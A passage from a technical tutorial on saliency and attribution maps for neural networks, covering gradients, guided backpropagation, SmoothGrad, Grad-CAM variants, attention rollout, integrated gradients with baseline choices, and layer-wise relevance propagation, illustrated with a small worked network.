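For a colour image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activations of every layer.
2. Choose the target, such as the logit for "dog", and give it a signal of 1. All other logits get 0.
3. Carry the signal backwards through the layers to the pixels. The result is one derivative for each red, green and blue value.
4. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
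5. Give each pixel the largest of its three values.

A pixel with the derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 therefore gets a score of 0.5. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and its map has 50,176 scores. The inputs in the worked example have no colour channels, so step 5 does not apply. For the logit y on the input (3, 1), step 3 gives (1, −3) and step 4 changes this to (1, 3).

Ayyar and colleagues point out that the backward pass normally stops just short of the input during training, because training adjusts the weights and not the pixels. Making a gradient map only requires continuing the pass one more step, to the input.

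For a hidden unit, the backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at that unit and 0 at the other units in its layer. In the worked network, starting from (1, 0, 0) at the hidden layer gives (1, −1), the gradient of h1. The layers above the unit don't affect this gradient, so even the forward pass can stop at the unit's layer. For the sum of a channel, every position in the channel gets a signal of 1. For a direction, each neuron's signal is its weight in that direction.

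Simonyan and colleagues tested how well such maps locate objects, using a network trained only on class labels, not object locations. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a segmentation program to outline the whole object. The program used the colours of the highest-scoring 5% of pixels as samples of the object and those of the lowest-scoring 30% as samples of the background. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image, this procedure failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner, which had been trained on object locations, failed on 29.9%. The maps clearly contain information about location, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

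### Three rules for a ReLU

The backward pass carries the signal through three kinds of operation in a convolutional network. At a convolution, it applies the filter from the forward pass, flipped. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region, it sends the signal to the position of that activation. At a ReLU, it either blocks the signal or lets it through.

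Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network to find out what in an image had activated a hidden unit. They kept one activation in a layer, set the others to zero, and passed the result back down to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this differs from computing a gradient only in the rule for ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two ReLU rules in *Striving for Simplicity* and called the result guided backpropagation.

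In the worked network, the signals that reach h1, h2 and h3 from the logit are 2, −1 and 4. On the input (3, 1), h1 and h2 are active and h3 is off.

| Method | A signal passes a ReLU if | Signals after the ReLUs | Map of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the neuron is active | 2, −1, 0 | (1, −3) |
| Deconvolutional network | the signal is positive | 2, 0, 4 | (2, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | the neuron is active and the signal is positive | 2, 0, 0 | (2, −2) |

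Each map is a weighted sum of the three neurons' input weights, (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The deconvolutional network's map is 2 × (1, −1) + 4 × (0, 1) = (2, 2). The positive score for x2 comes from h3, which is off, but raising x2 slightly would lower y. Guided backpropagation leaves out h3, but it also leaves out h2, the neuron that lowers y, so x1 scores 2 although the true derivative is 1. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither method computes a true gradient.

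The choice of rule matters less for target units near the pixels, because fewer ReLUs lie between them and the input. With h1 as the target, all three methods give (1, −1), because h1 is active and its signal of 1 is positive.

Without pooling, nothing in the deconvolutional network's backward pass depends on the image, because its rule for ReLUs uses only the signal being passed back. In the worked network, which has no pooling, the map of y is (2, 2) for every input. Springenberg and colleagues saw this problem in a network built entirely from convolutions, where the deconvolutional network produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures with or without pooling.

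Guided backpropagation also leaves much of the map blank. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant in which a pixel stands out only if a path of active neurons and positive derivatives connects it to the target, so the map has many more zeros than the gradient. In this variant, x2 would score 0, since its only link to h1 is negative. The standard rule is less strict because it applies to the total signal at each neuron, so a negative link can survive if positive ones outweigh it. It also has no ReLU after the last step to the pixels, so x2 can score −2.

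In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the photographs that most activated one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but their maps all highlighted grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also pictured the first two layers of an earlier network and found artefacts from coarse sampling. They then reduced the first layer's filters from 11 to 7 pixels and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, which also improved the network's accuracy.

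### Why cleaner maps can be less informative

Maps from guided backpropagation often look like careful drawings of the object. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that this is because the method partly reconstructs the image.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose eight neurons take the same two-pixel patch as input, with weights (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). On the patch (3, 1), the active neurons are those with weights (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If each receives a signal of 1, the map is the sum of these weights, (3, 1), which is the patch itself. A neuron is active when its weights resemble the patch, so the sum of the active neurons' weights tends to reproduce the patch.

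Plain gradients avoid this because their signals can be negative. If the neurons with the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) receive a signal of 1 and the other two active neurons receive −1, the map is (1, 1). Reversing the sign of all four signals changes the map to (−1, −1). The map therefore depends on the target, which determines the signals. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals, so its map points roughly towards the patch whatever the target is.

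The match in the example is exact because of the numbers chosen, but Nie and colleagues proved a general version for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. As the number of filters grows, the guided map of any logit approaches the input image, while the gradient map is random noise. The deconvolutional network also gives noise unless the network being explained has max-pooling. Pooling usually selects active neurons, so sending the signal back to the selected positions has nearly the same effect as checking which neurons are active.

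The reconstruction also depends on small filters, since a few hundred filters can cover the possible patterns in a small patch but not those in a whole image. In a network without convolutions, where every neuron takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

Training changes the weights, so the proof does not carry over directly. Filters in a trained network respond to edges and other specific patterns. Patches without these patterns disappear from the map, leaving a clean picture with little background. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by comparing the maps of two randomly chosen logits for 10,000 photographs. The gradient maps differed much more than the maps from the other two methods. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat.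 This changed the gradient map considerably but hardly affected the other two.

These tests show that guided maps depend little on the class. The tests are weaker evidence that gradient maps are informative about the class, because two noisy maps can differ at nearly every pixel and still cover the same object. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which gradient maps also tended to be insensitive to the class.

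The same problem may affect hidden units. As part of their explanation, Nie and colleagues say that the weights leading into different neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, so the guided maps of any two neurons there should be almost the same. They illustrate this with only two neurons. If it holds for the others, a guided map cannot show what distinguishes one unit in that layer from another. There is some more favourable evidence for units in convolutional layers. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the part of a picture that the deconvolutional network had highlighted for a channel, the channel's activity dropped sharply. The map had therefore highlighted the right region, although this does not confirm the details inside it.

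Nie and colleagues' work with random weights is related to the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which checks whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's trained weights.

### Noise and averaging

Plain gradient maps usually look like scattered dots that are only somewhat denser on the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the input. They changed a photograph gradually, by amounts too small to see, and recorded the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives changed substantially.

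ReLUs make such jumps possible. In the worked network, the gradient of y is (1, −3) at the input (3, 1.99) and (1, 1) at (3, 2.01), because h3 switches on in between. A large network has many thousands of ReLUs, and even a small change to an image can switch some of them on or off.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M for each noisy copy, and averages them:

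SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k M(x + ε_k).

The noise ε_k follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On Inception V3, Smilkov and colleagues got the best pictures when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change when they averaged more than 50 copies. A typical SmoothGrad map takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with one of each for the plain gradient.

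VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but computes the variance of each score instead of the mean:

VarGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k M(x + ε_k)² − SmoothGrad(x)².

With σ = 0.1 and very many copies, the signed maps of y come out as follows:

| Input | Gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, −3) | (1, −3) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 1.9) | (1, −3) | (1, −2.4) | (0, 2.1) |
| (3, 2.1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.4) | (0, 2.1) |

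At (3, 1.9), x2 exceeds 2 in about 16% of the noisy copies, which switches h3 on and moves the average derivative for x2 from −3 to −2.4. The jump between the last two inputs shrinks from 4 to 2.8. VarGrad measures how unstable a derivative is, so a high score is neither a sensitivity nor a contribution. It gives x1 a score of 0 everywhere in the table because the derivative for x1 is stable, although raising x1 always raises y.

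Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached the same conclusion about VarGrad by writing both methods as Taylor series. The series for VarGrad contains only second and higher derivatives of the target, so adding a linear function to the target would change the gradient but not VarGrad.

The series for SmoothGrad consists of the gradient plus terms with higher derivatives, but this does not support their further conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. For a single input, the series begins M + σ²M″/2, as does the Taylor series of a Gaussian blur of M. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, in which the target is averaged over the noise. Taylor series also describe the logits of ReLU networks poorly, because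 the logits' higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere. At (3, 1.9), these derivatives are all zero, so the series would give a VarGrad of 0, but the actual value for x2 is 2.1.

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the smoothed model only if it averages the signed maps before taking any absolute values. At the input (3, 2), the derivative for x2 is −3 in half of the noisy copies and 1 in the other half. Their average is −1, which has absolute value 1, but averaging their absolute values gives 2, which is not the size of the smoothed model's derivative.

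Averaging makes maps more stable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers. One measure was how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower scores mean more stability. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.77 and SmoothGrad 0.24. On the transformer ViT-B/16, they scored 2.69 and 0.70. VarGrad scored 0.61 on ResNet-50 but 73.5 on Swin-B, another transformer, where a few images with extreme variances dominated the average score.

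A stable map can still be inaccurate. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random photographs and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but they had no correct maps to compare them with. They left open whether the dots are an artefact or the network relies on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes this as uncertain. If the dots reflect the network's behaviour on the exact image, averaging removes real information. A SmoothGrad map is best understood as describing a neighbourhood of similar images, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on σ.

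### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Another way to avoid noisy pixel gradients is to stop the backward pass at an inner layer, compute a score for each position there, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced the first widely used method of this kind, class activation mapping (CAM), in 2015. It requires a network that averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes the logits as weighted sums of these averages. If A^k_ij is the activation of channel k at position (i, j) and w_k is the channel's weight in the logit, the map is

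CAM_ij = Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij.

The average of these scores over all positions, plus the logit's bias, equals the logit. CAM therefore divides the logit among the positions of the last layer, but not among the pixels.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction on the network's design by replacing the weights with average gradients. For a target t and a layer with Z positions, it computes

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂t/∂A^k_ij and GradCAM_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij).

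In a network designed for CAM, the gradient of a logit is w_k/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, divided by Z and with negative scores set to zero. In other networks, the gradient can vary between positions, and the average that Grad-CAM uses may not match the gradient at any of them.

HiResCAM skips the averaging. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe it as multiplying each activation by its own gradient. Adding up these products over the channels gives

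HiResCAM_ij = Σ_k (∂t/∂A^k_ij) · A^k_ij.

The difference is visible in a layer with two channels and four positions:

| Position | Channel 1: activation, gradient | Channel 2: activation, gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 3 | 0, −1 | 4 | 12 |
| Top right | 0, 1 | 3, −1 | 0 (−3 before ReLU) | −3 |
| Bottom left | 2, −1 | 1, −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Bottom right | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0 | 0 |

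The average gradients are 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2. At the bottom left, Grad-CAM computes 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1 and marks the position as supporting the target. But both gradients there are negative, so raising either activation would lower the target. HiResCAM gives the position −3. If the rest of the network is linear and has no biases, the HiResCAM scores add up to the target's value, which is 6 in this example.

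Rebuffi and colleagues use this averaging to explain why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers. In a network such as ResNet-50, which averages its last layer over all positions, the gradient at that layer is the same at every position, so averaging it loses no information. At earlier layers, the gradient varies between positions, and much of the information about the class lies in this variation. The features are also less specific to the class. For several methods, Rebuffi and colleagues located objects better with a weighted average of maps from all layers than with the best single layer.

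HiResCAM follows the gradient more closely than Grad-CAM, but its maps do not always do better in tests. Poolpol and colleagues tested both methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, which should be small if the scores are right. The area was 0.336 for Grad-CAM, 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.512 for a random order. The comparison covers only 116 test scans and one network with an accuracy of 57%, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Grad-CAM may have done better because it averages the gradient over positions, which reduces noise much as SmoothGrad does by averaging over noisy copies of the input.

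### Grad-CAM for a hidden unit

To apply Grad-CAM to a hidden unit, one uses the unit's activation as the target t and takes the gradients at a layer below it. The layer must be lower because, if the target is a channel's average and the gradients come from that channel's own layer, only that channel has a nonzero weight, and the result is its activation map, rescaled.

Averaging the gradients causes another problem for a neuron at a single position. Suppose that a neuron depends only on the top-left activation of channel 1 in the table, with a weight of 4, so its value is 16. The gradient is 4 at the top left and 0 at the other three positions, so the average is 1. Grad-CAM then gives the top left a score of 4 and the bottom left a score of 2, even though the bottom left cannot affect the neuron. HiResCAM gives them scores of 16 and 0. On a grid of 7 by 7 positions, a neuron with a 3-by-3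 filter depends on at most 9 of the 49 positions, but Grad-CAM can assign nonzero scores to all 49.

HiResCAM is therefore the safer choice for single neurons. Grad-CAM suits units that combine a whole layer in the same way at every position better, such as the average of a later channel or an SAE latent computed from such averages.

### The cost in resolution

The last layer of many image classifiers has a grid of 7 by 7 positions. When this grid is stretched over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each score covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The map contains 49 scores, while a gradient map has 50,176. Enlarging the grid usually blends neighbouring scores into smooth blobs, which adds no information. If an eye and a nose fall into the same square, they share one score and can't be told apart on the map.

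As with an activation map, the evidence for a score may lie outside its square, because a position's receptive field can be much larger than that square.

Nishankar and colleagues measured how much this matters on 1,000 photographs with precise object outlines. On three of the eight networks, the highest score in the Grad-CAM map always fell inside a rectangle around the object. This was an easy test, because the rectangles covered 59% of the image on average. On these networks, only 51% to 60% of the total score lay within the object's outline, compared with 18% for a random map. On ResNet-50, the share was 58% for both Grad-CAM and VarGrad and 44% for the plain gradient.

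Such figures measure how well a map matches an object. A network may also use the background, and a correct map would then extend beyond the object. But the map's resolution is too low to tell whether scores just outside the object come from the network's use of the background or from the size of the squares.

### Patch grids in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no channels laid out over an image, but their patch tokens can be used instead. ViT-B/16 divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide. It keeps one list of numbers for each of these 196 patches and one more for the class token, from which it computes the logits. To make a map, one drops the class token, arranges the scores of the other tokens in a 14-by-14 grid, and enlarges the grid. Su and Luo (2026) use these steps for their own method in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. For Grad-CAM,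 each entry in the tokens' lists serves as a channel.

Grad-CAM would give a blank map if applied after the last block of layers, because the logits there depend only on the class token and the gradient for every patch token is zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore applied it at the start of the last block, before its attention layer passes information from the patches to the class token.

With this adjustment, 56% of the Grad-CAM score on ViT-B/16 fell within the object's outline, almost as much as on ResNet-50. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation, the share was only 27%. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of information across the whole image, which made the activations in the last layer more uniform. The grid still had 7 by 7 positions, but each position no longer carried much information about the part of the image beneath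 it.

### Attention rollout

Transformers also compute attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from every other token. One could display the weights of the class token in the last layer as a map, but by then the patch tokens have already exchanged information. Attention rollout tries to account for this by combining the weights of all layers. If A_l is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads, and I is the identity matrix, the rollout is

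R_l = ½ · (A_l + I) · R_(l−1), with R_0 = I.

The identity matrix represents the shortcut that preserves each token's own content, and the factor of ½ gives the shortcut and attention equal weight. The map is the class token's row of the final table, without that token's own entry.

One example is a transformer with a class token, two patches and two layers. In the first layer, patch 2 attends entirely to patch 1, and the other tokens attend to themselves. In the second, the class token attends entirely to patch 2, so the last layer's weights alone put everything on patch 2. Rollout leaves 0.5 on the class token and gives each patch 0.25, because part of what the class token took from patch 2 came from patch 1.

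The rollout formula has no term for a target, so "dog" and "cat" get the same map. All hidden units at a given token also share one map, which is read from that token's row instead of the class token's. Rollout also leaves out what the tokens pass on and whether later layers use it.

In Nishankar and colleagues' comparison, rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but largely because its maps were nearly flat. Its highest score fell inside the rectangle around the object in 64% of cases, compared with 61% for a random point. Rollout did better in Poolpol and colleagues' test on breast scans, where removing patches in its order gave an area of 0.413, against 0.512 for a random order (lower is better). Grad-CAM scored 0.336, but when they averaged its maps over all classes to make the comparison fair, its area rose to 0.475, so much of its advantage over rollout in that test came from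 having a target class.

Other methods make attention maps specific to a target by multiplying the attention weights by gradients. Su and Luo's method, BiCAM, does this in the later layers and keeps negative scores. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it gives the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative ones for the class "tusker", and the reverse for "zebra". Su and Luo tested it by removing patches from the lowest score to the highest, then in the opposite order, and measuring the gap between the two results. On ImageNet photographs, the gap was 0.38 for BiCAM and 0.27 for rollout. A map without a target cannot separate objects from two classes, and on photographs with such objects the gap was 0.46 for BiCAM and 0.15 for rollout.

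## Dividing a unit's value among the input parts

The gradient can fail to measure an input's contribution even in a network with one input and one ReLU. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives x a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that a map of contributions needs more than the gradient at the input.

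The outputs of large networks flatten out in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in Distill, plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 as a photograph fades in from black. The output for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the full photograph doesn't reflect most of the rise.

Gradient times input, the simplest attempt to measure contributions, multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. For a weighted sum without a bias, the products are the terms of the sum. For y in the worked network on the input (3, 1), the gradient is (1, −3) and the scores are (3, −3), which add up to 0, although y is 1. The method also fails in the flat region, where the gradient is 0 and the score is therefore 2 × 0 = 0. Ancona and colleagues report that researchers first proposed it to sharpen maps,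 and that it remains unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself. Multiplying by the image copies the image's edges into the map.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the gradient at the input with its average along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

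For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives 1, which is the full rise in the output.

In the worked network, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α). Neuron h1 is active along the whole line, and h3 is inactive throughout. Neuron h2 is active when 3α + α exceeds 1, which is when α > 1/4.

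| Stretch of the line | Active neurons | Gradient of y |
|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 1/4 | h1 | (2, −2) |
| α from 1/4 to 1 | h1, h2 | (1, −3) |
| Average over the line | | (1.25, −2.75) |

Multiplying the average by the distances travelled, 3 and 1, gives (3.75, −2.75). These scores add up to 1, which is y at the input minus y at the baseline.

As α increases, each input part changes at a constant rate x_i − x′_i, so the output changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate over the whole line gives the total change in the output. Integrating a single term of the sum gives the score of one input part, so the scores add up to the total change. Bau describes integrated gradients this way, as a line integral split among the pixels.

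The same formula works for a hidden unit. With h2 as the target, the gradient is (0, 0) on the first quarter of the line and (1, 1) on the rest, so the scores are (2.25, 0.75). They add up to 3, the activation of h2, while the scores from gradient times input add up to 4. Integrated gradients gives the bias of −1 no score of its own, but the bias lowers both scores because it makes h2 switch on later along the line.

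### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method they could justify without testing it on images, because they could not tell whether a bad test result came from the method, the network or the altered images. So they started from properties that any map of contributions should have.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one part and the outputs differ, that part has a nonzero score |
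| Dummy | A part that the function does not depend on has a score of zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same maps |
| Linearity | The map of a weighted sum of targets is the weighted sum of their maps |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the target minus its value at the baseline |

Integrated gradients satisfies all five properties. The worked network, where y = 2h1 − h2 + 4h3, illustrates linearity. The scores are (3, −1) for h1, (2.25, 0.75) for h2 and (0, 0) for h3, so the scores for y should be 2 × (3, −1) − (2.25, 0.75) + 4 × (0, 0) = (3.75, −2.75), which matches the scores found earlier.

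But other methods satisfy all five as well, because the argument for completeness works for any path from the baseline to the input. Suppose that x1 moves first, from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and x2 moves second. The logit y rises from 0 to 4 and then falls to 1, so the scores are (4, −3). If x2 moves first, y stays at 0 until x1 moves, and the scores are (1, 0). All three pairs of scores add up to 1, yet x2 strongly lowers y in two of them and has no effect in the third. (Averaging over all such orders gives the Shapley values, which black-box methods often estimate.)

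Sundararajan and colleagues single out the straight line by adding a symmetry axiom. It requires two parts of the input to have equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. They argue that the straight line is the only path that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper gives four other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and a combination of symmetry with monotonicity.

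The axioms narrow the choice of method but don't determine a single one. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Completeness doesn't guarantee a useful map, and for some questions about a network's behaviour, complete and linear methods provably do no better than guessing.

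Integrated gradients has still helped find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The network's design never fully combined the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds contributed identically.

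### How many steps to take

A program can't compute the integral exactly for a large network, so it averages the gradient at m points along the line. Taking the midpoints of m equal stretches, the worked network gives the following results:

| Samples m | Scores for y | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −3) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, −2.67) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | (3.75, −2.75) | 1 | 0 |
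| 5 | (3.6, −2.8) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the target they should add up to. With four samples the gap is zero, because one sample falls before h2 switches on and three fall after, which matches the true proportions. With five samples the gap is slightly larger, so adding a step does not always shrink it.

Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the exact value, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend computing the gap and increasing m if it is too large. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests judging the gap relative to the output. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so it is tempting to use fewer. Melander and colleagues used only 10 steps for their channel contributions. Computing the gap would show whether 10 were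 enough for a given image.

A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but does not guarantee them, because errors in different scores can cancel. For the target ReLU(x1 − 0.4) − ReLU(x2 − 0.4) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the correct scores are (0.6, −0.6). A single sample at the midpoint gives (1, −1), but the gap is 0 in both cases. It is safer to also double the number of steps and check whether the map changes.

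### The baseline is part of the question

Changing the baseline changes both the total and the way it is divided:

| Baseline | y at the baseline | Scores for y on (3, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (3.75, −2.75) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 4 | (0, −3) | −3 |
| Average over (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −0.5 | (2.875, −1.375) | 1.5 |

All of these maps are correct, but each divides up a different change in y. With the baseline (1, 1), x2 has a score of 0 because its value is the same in the baseline and the input, even though y depends on it. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates every score into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. For x2, the distance is 0 and the average gradient is −3. Looking at the second factor alone reveals such cases, but that factor does not measure a contribution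 to the change in y.

In images, this means that a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal get scores of zero. In the paper's medical example, a baseline of 0 would give a patient with a blood sugar level of 0 a score of 0 for blood sugar, even though that level would be fatal.

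Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the target is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the target itself. The baseline should also carry no signal. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring the score for "elephant" to zero, but if the altered photograph were the baseline, the map would partly reflect that change. They suggest a black image as the baseline for images, and for text a zero vector in place of each word's vector. No real word has a zero vector, but training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors.

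Anyone making a saliency map for a hidden unit has to check that unit's activation at the baseline. A unit that detects dark areas may be most active on a black image. The scores for a photograph would then add up to a negative number even if the photograph activates the unit, and black pixels would still score zero.

The usual candidates for images have different weaknesses:

| Baseline | Reason to use it | Weakness |
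|---|---|---|
| Black image | Shows no object, and class scores are usually near zero | Black pixels score zero |
| Blurred copy of the image | Removes detail but keeps the rough colours | Smooth areas score low because blurring hardly changes them |
| One image of random noise | No colour is excluded in advance | Pixels that match the noise by chance score near zero |
| Average over many noise images | Chance matches even out | Needs more passes, and the noise looks nothing like a photograph |
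| Average over training images | Every baseline is a realistic image | Converges slowly, and the baselines contain objects of their own |

Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, reduces the computation needed to average over baselines. For each sample, it draws a new baseline x′ from the chosen distribution and a new α between 0 and 1, then computes (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i at the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x. It averages the results over all samples. The scores add up to the target minus its average value over the baselines. With the same number of samples, the completeness gap is larger than with a fixed baseline, because both the baseline and the position on the line vary.

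*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses up to 16 baselines of Gaussian noise that do not depend on the image, so the method needs no training data. Noise centred on the image itself, which the Distill article also tries, is a doubtful baseline for measuring contributions. Such a baseline is on average the image being explained, so for a linear target every score would average to zero.

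*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects to averaging over baselines because it gives every baseline the same weight, however poorly it suits the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out a problem with the points between baseline and input. A line from a black image begins among inputs unlike any in the training data, where nothing constrained the gradients. A line from a blurred copy of the input may stay closer to real photographs.

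Tests have not shown which baseline is best. The Distill article removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured how far the logit fell. Averages over training images and over uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that the test favours maps whose baseline represents missing information the same way the test does.

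*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines using a ResNet-18 and 500 photographs. Its score combines tests that insert and delete pixels in the order given by the map, and a higher score is better. Guided integrated gradients and spectral integrated gradients are variants of integrated gradients that replace its straight path with a different one.

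| Method | Black (zero) | Average colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For integrated gradients, switching from a zero baseline to a blurred one nearly doubled the score. But each of the three methods did best with a different baseline on the same network, photographs and test. The path from the baseline to the input also matters, partly because a straight line can pass through regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients, which accumulate as noise in the map (*Guided Integrated Gradients*, 2021).

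A black baseline is a poor default when the object or the unit's preferred pattern may be dark. Comparing maps from two or three baselines takes little extra work, and a region that scores high with all of them is a more reliable finding than one that scores high only with the black baseline.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no path and only one backward pass. As in concept relevance propagation, which builds on LRP, the pass starts with the target's value and divides it layer by layer. The amount at each neuron is its relevance, and the most basic rule for dividing it is the epsilon rule. If neuron j computes the sum z_j = Σ_i w_ij·x_i + b_j before its nonlinear function and has relevance R_j, then input i of that neuron receives

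R_i←j = w_ij·x_i / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j.

Each input's share is proportional to what it added to the sum. The small number ε prevents division by zero and absorbs a little relevance. Leaving ε aside, h1, h2 and h3 in the worked network have the relevances 4, −3 and 0, which are their terms in the logit. The epsilon rule then divides these among the inputs and the biases:

| Neuron | Relevance | To x1 | To x2 | To the bias |
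|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| h2 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

For h2, the sum before the ReLU is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the bias supplied −1/3 of it and receives −1/3 of h2's relevance of −3, which is 1. The map is (3, −3), which sums to 0 instead of 1 because it leaves out the bias's share. Relevance is conserved only if the bias counts as a recipient. Some versions divide the bias's share equally among the inputs, which here gives (3.5, −2.5). These scores add up to 1, but nothing in the network justifies the equal split.

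Gradient times input also gave the map (3, −3). Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods always agree, apart from the effect of ε, if ReLU is the network's only nonlinear function and the network does not multiply activations together. In effect, the epsilon rule replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. The derivative and the ratio are both 1 for an active ReLU and both 0 for an inactive one. LRP with the epsilon rule therefore has the same failure described at the start of this section. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns the entire output to the bias and 0 to x.

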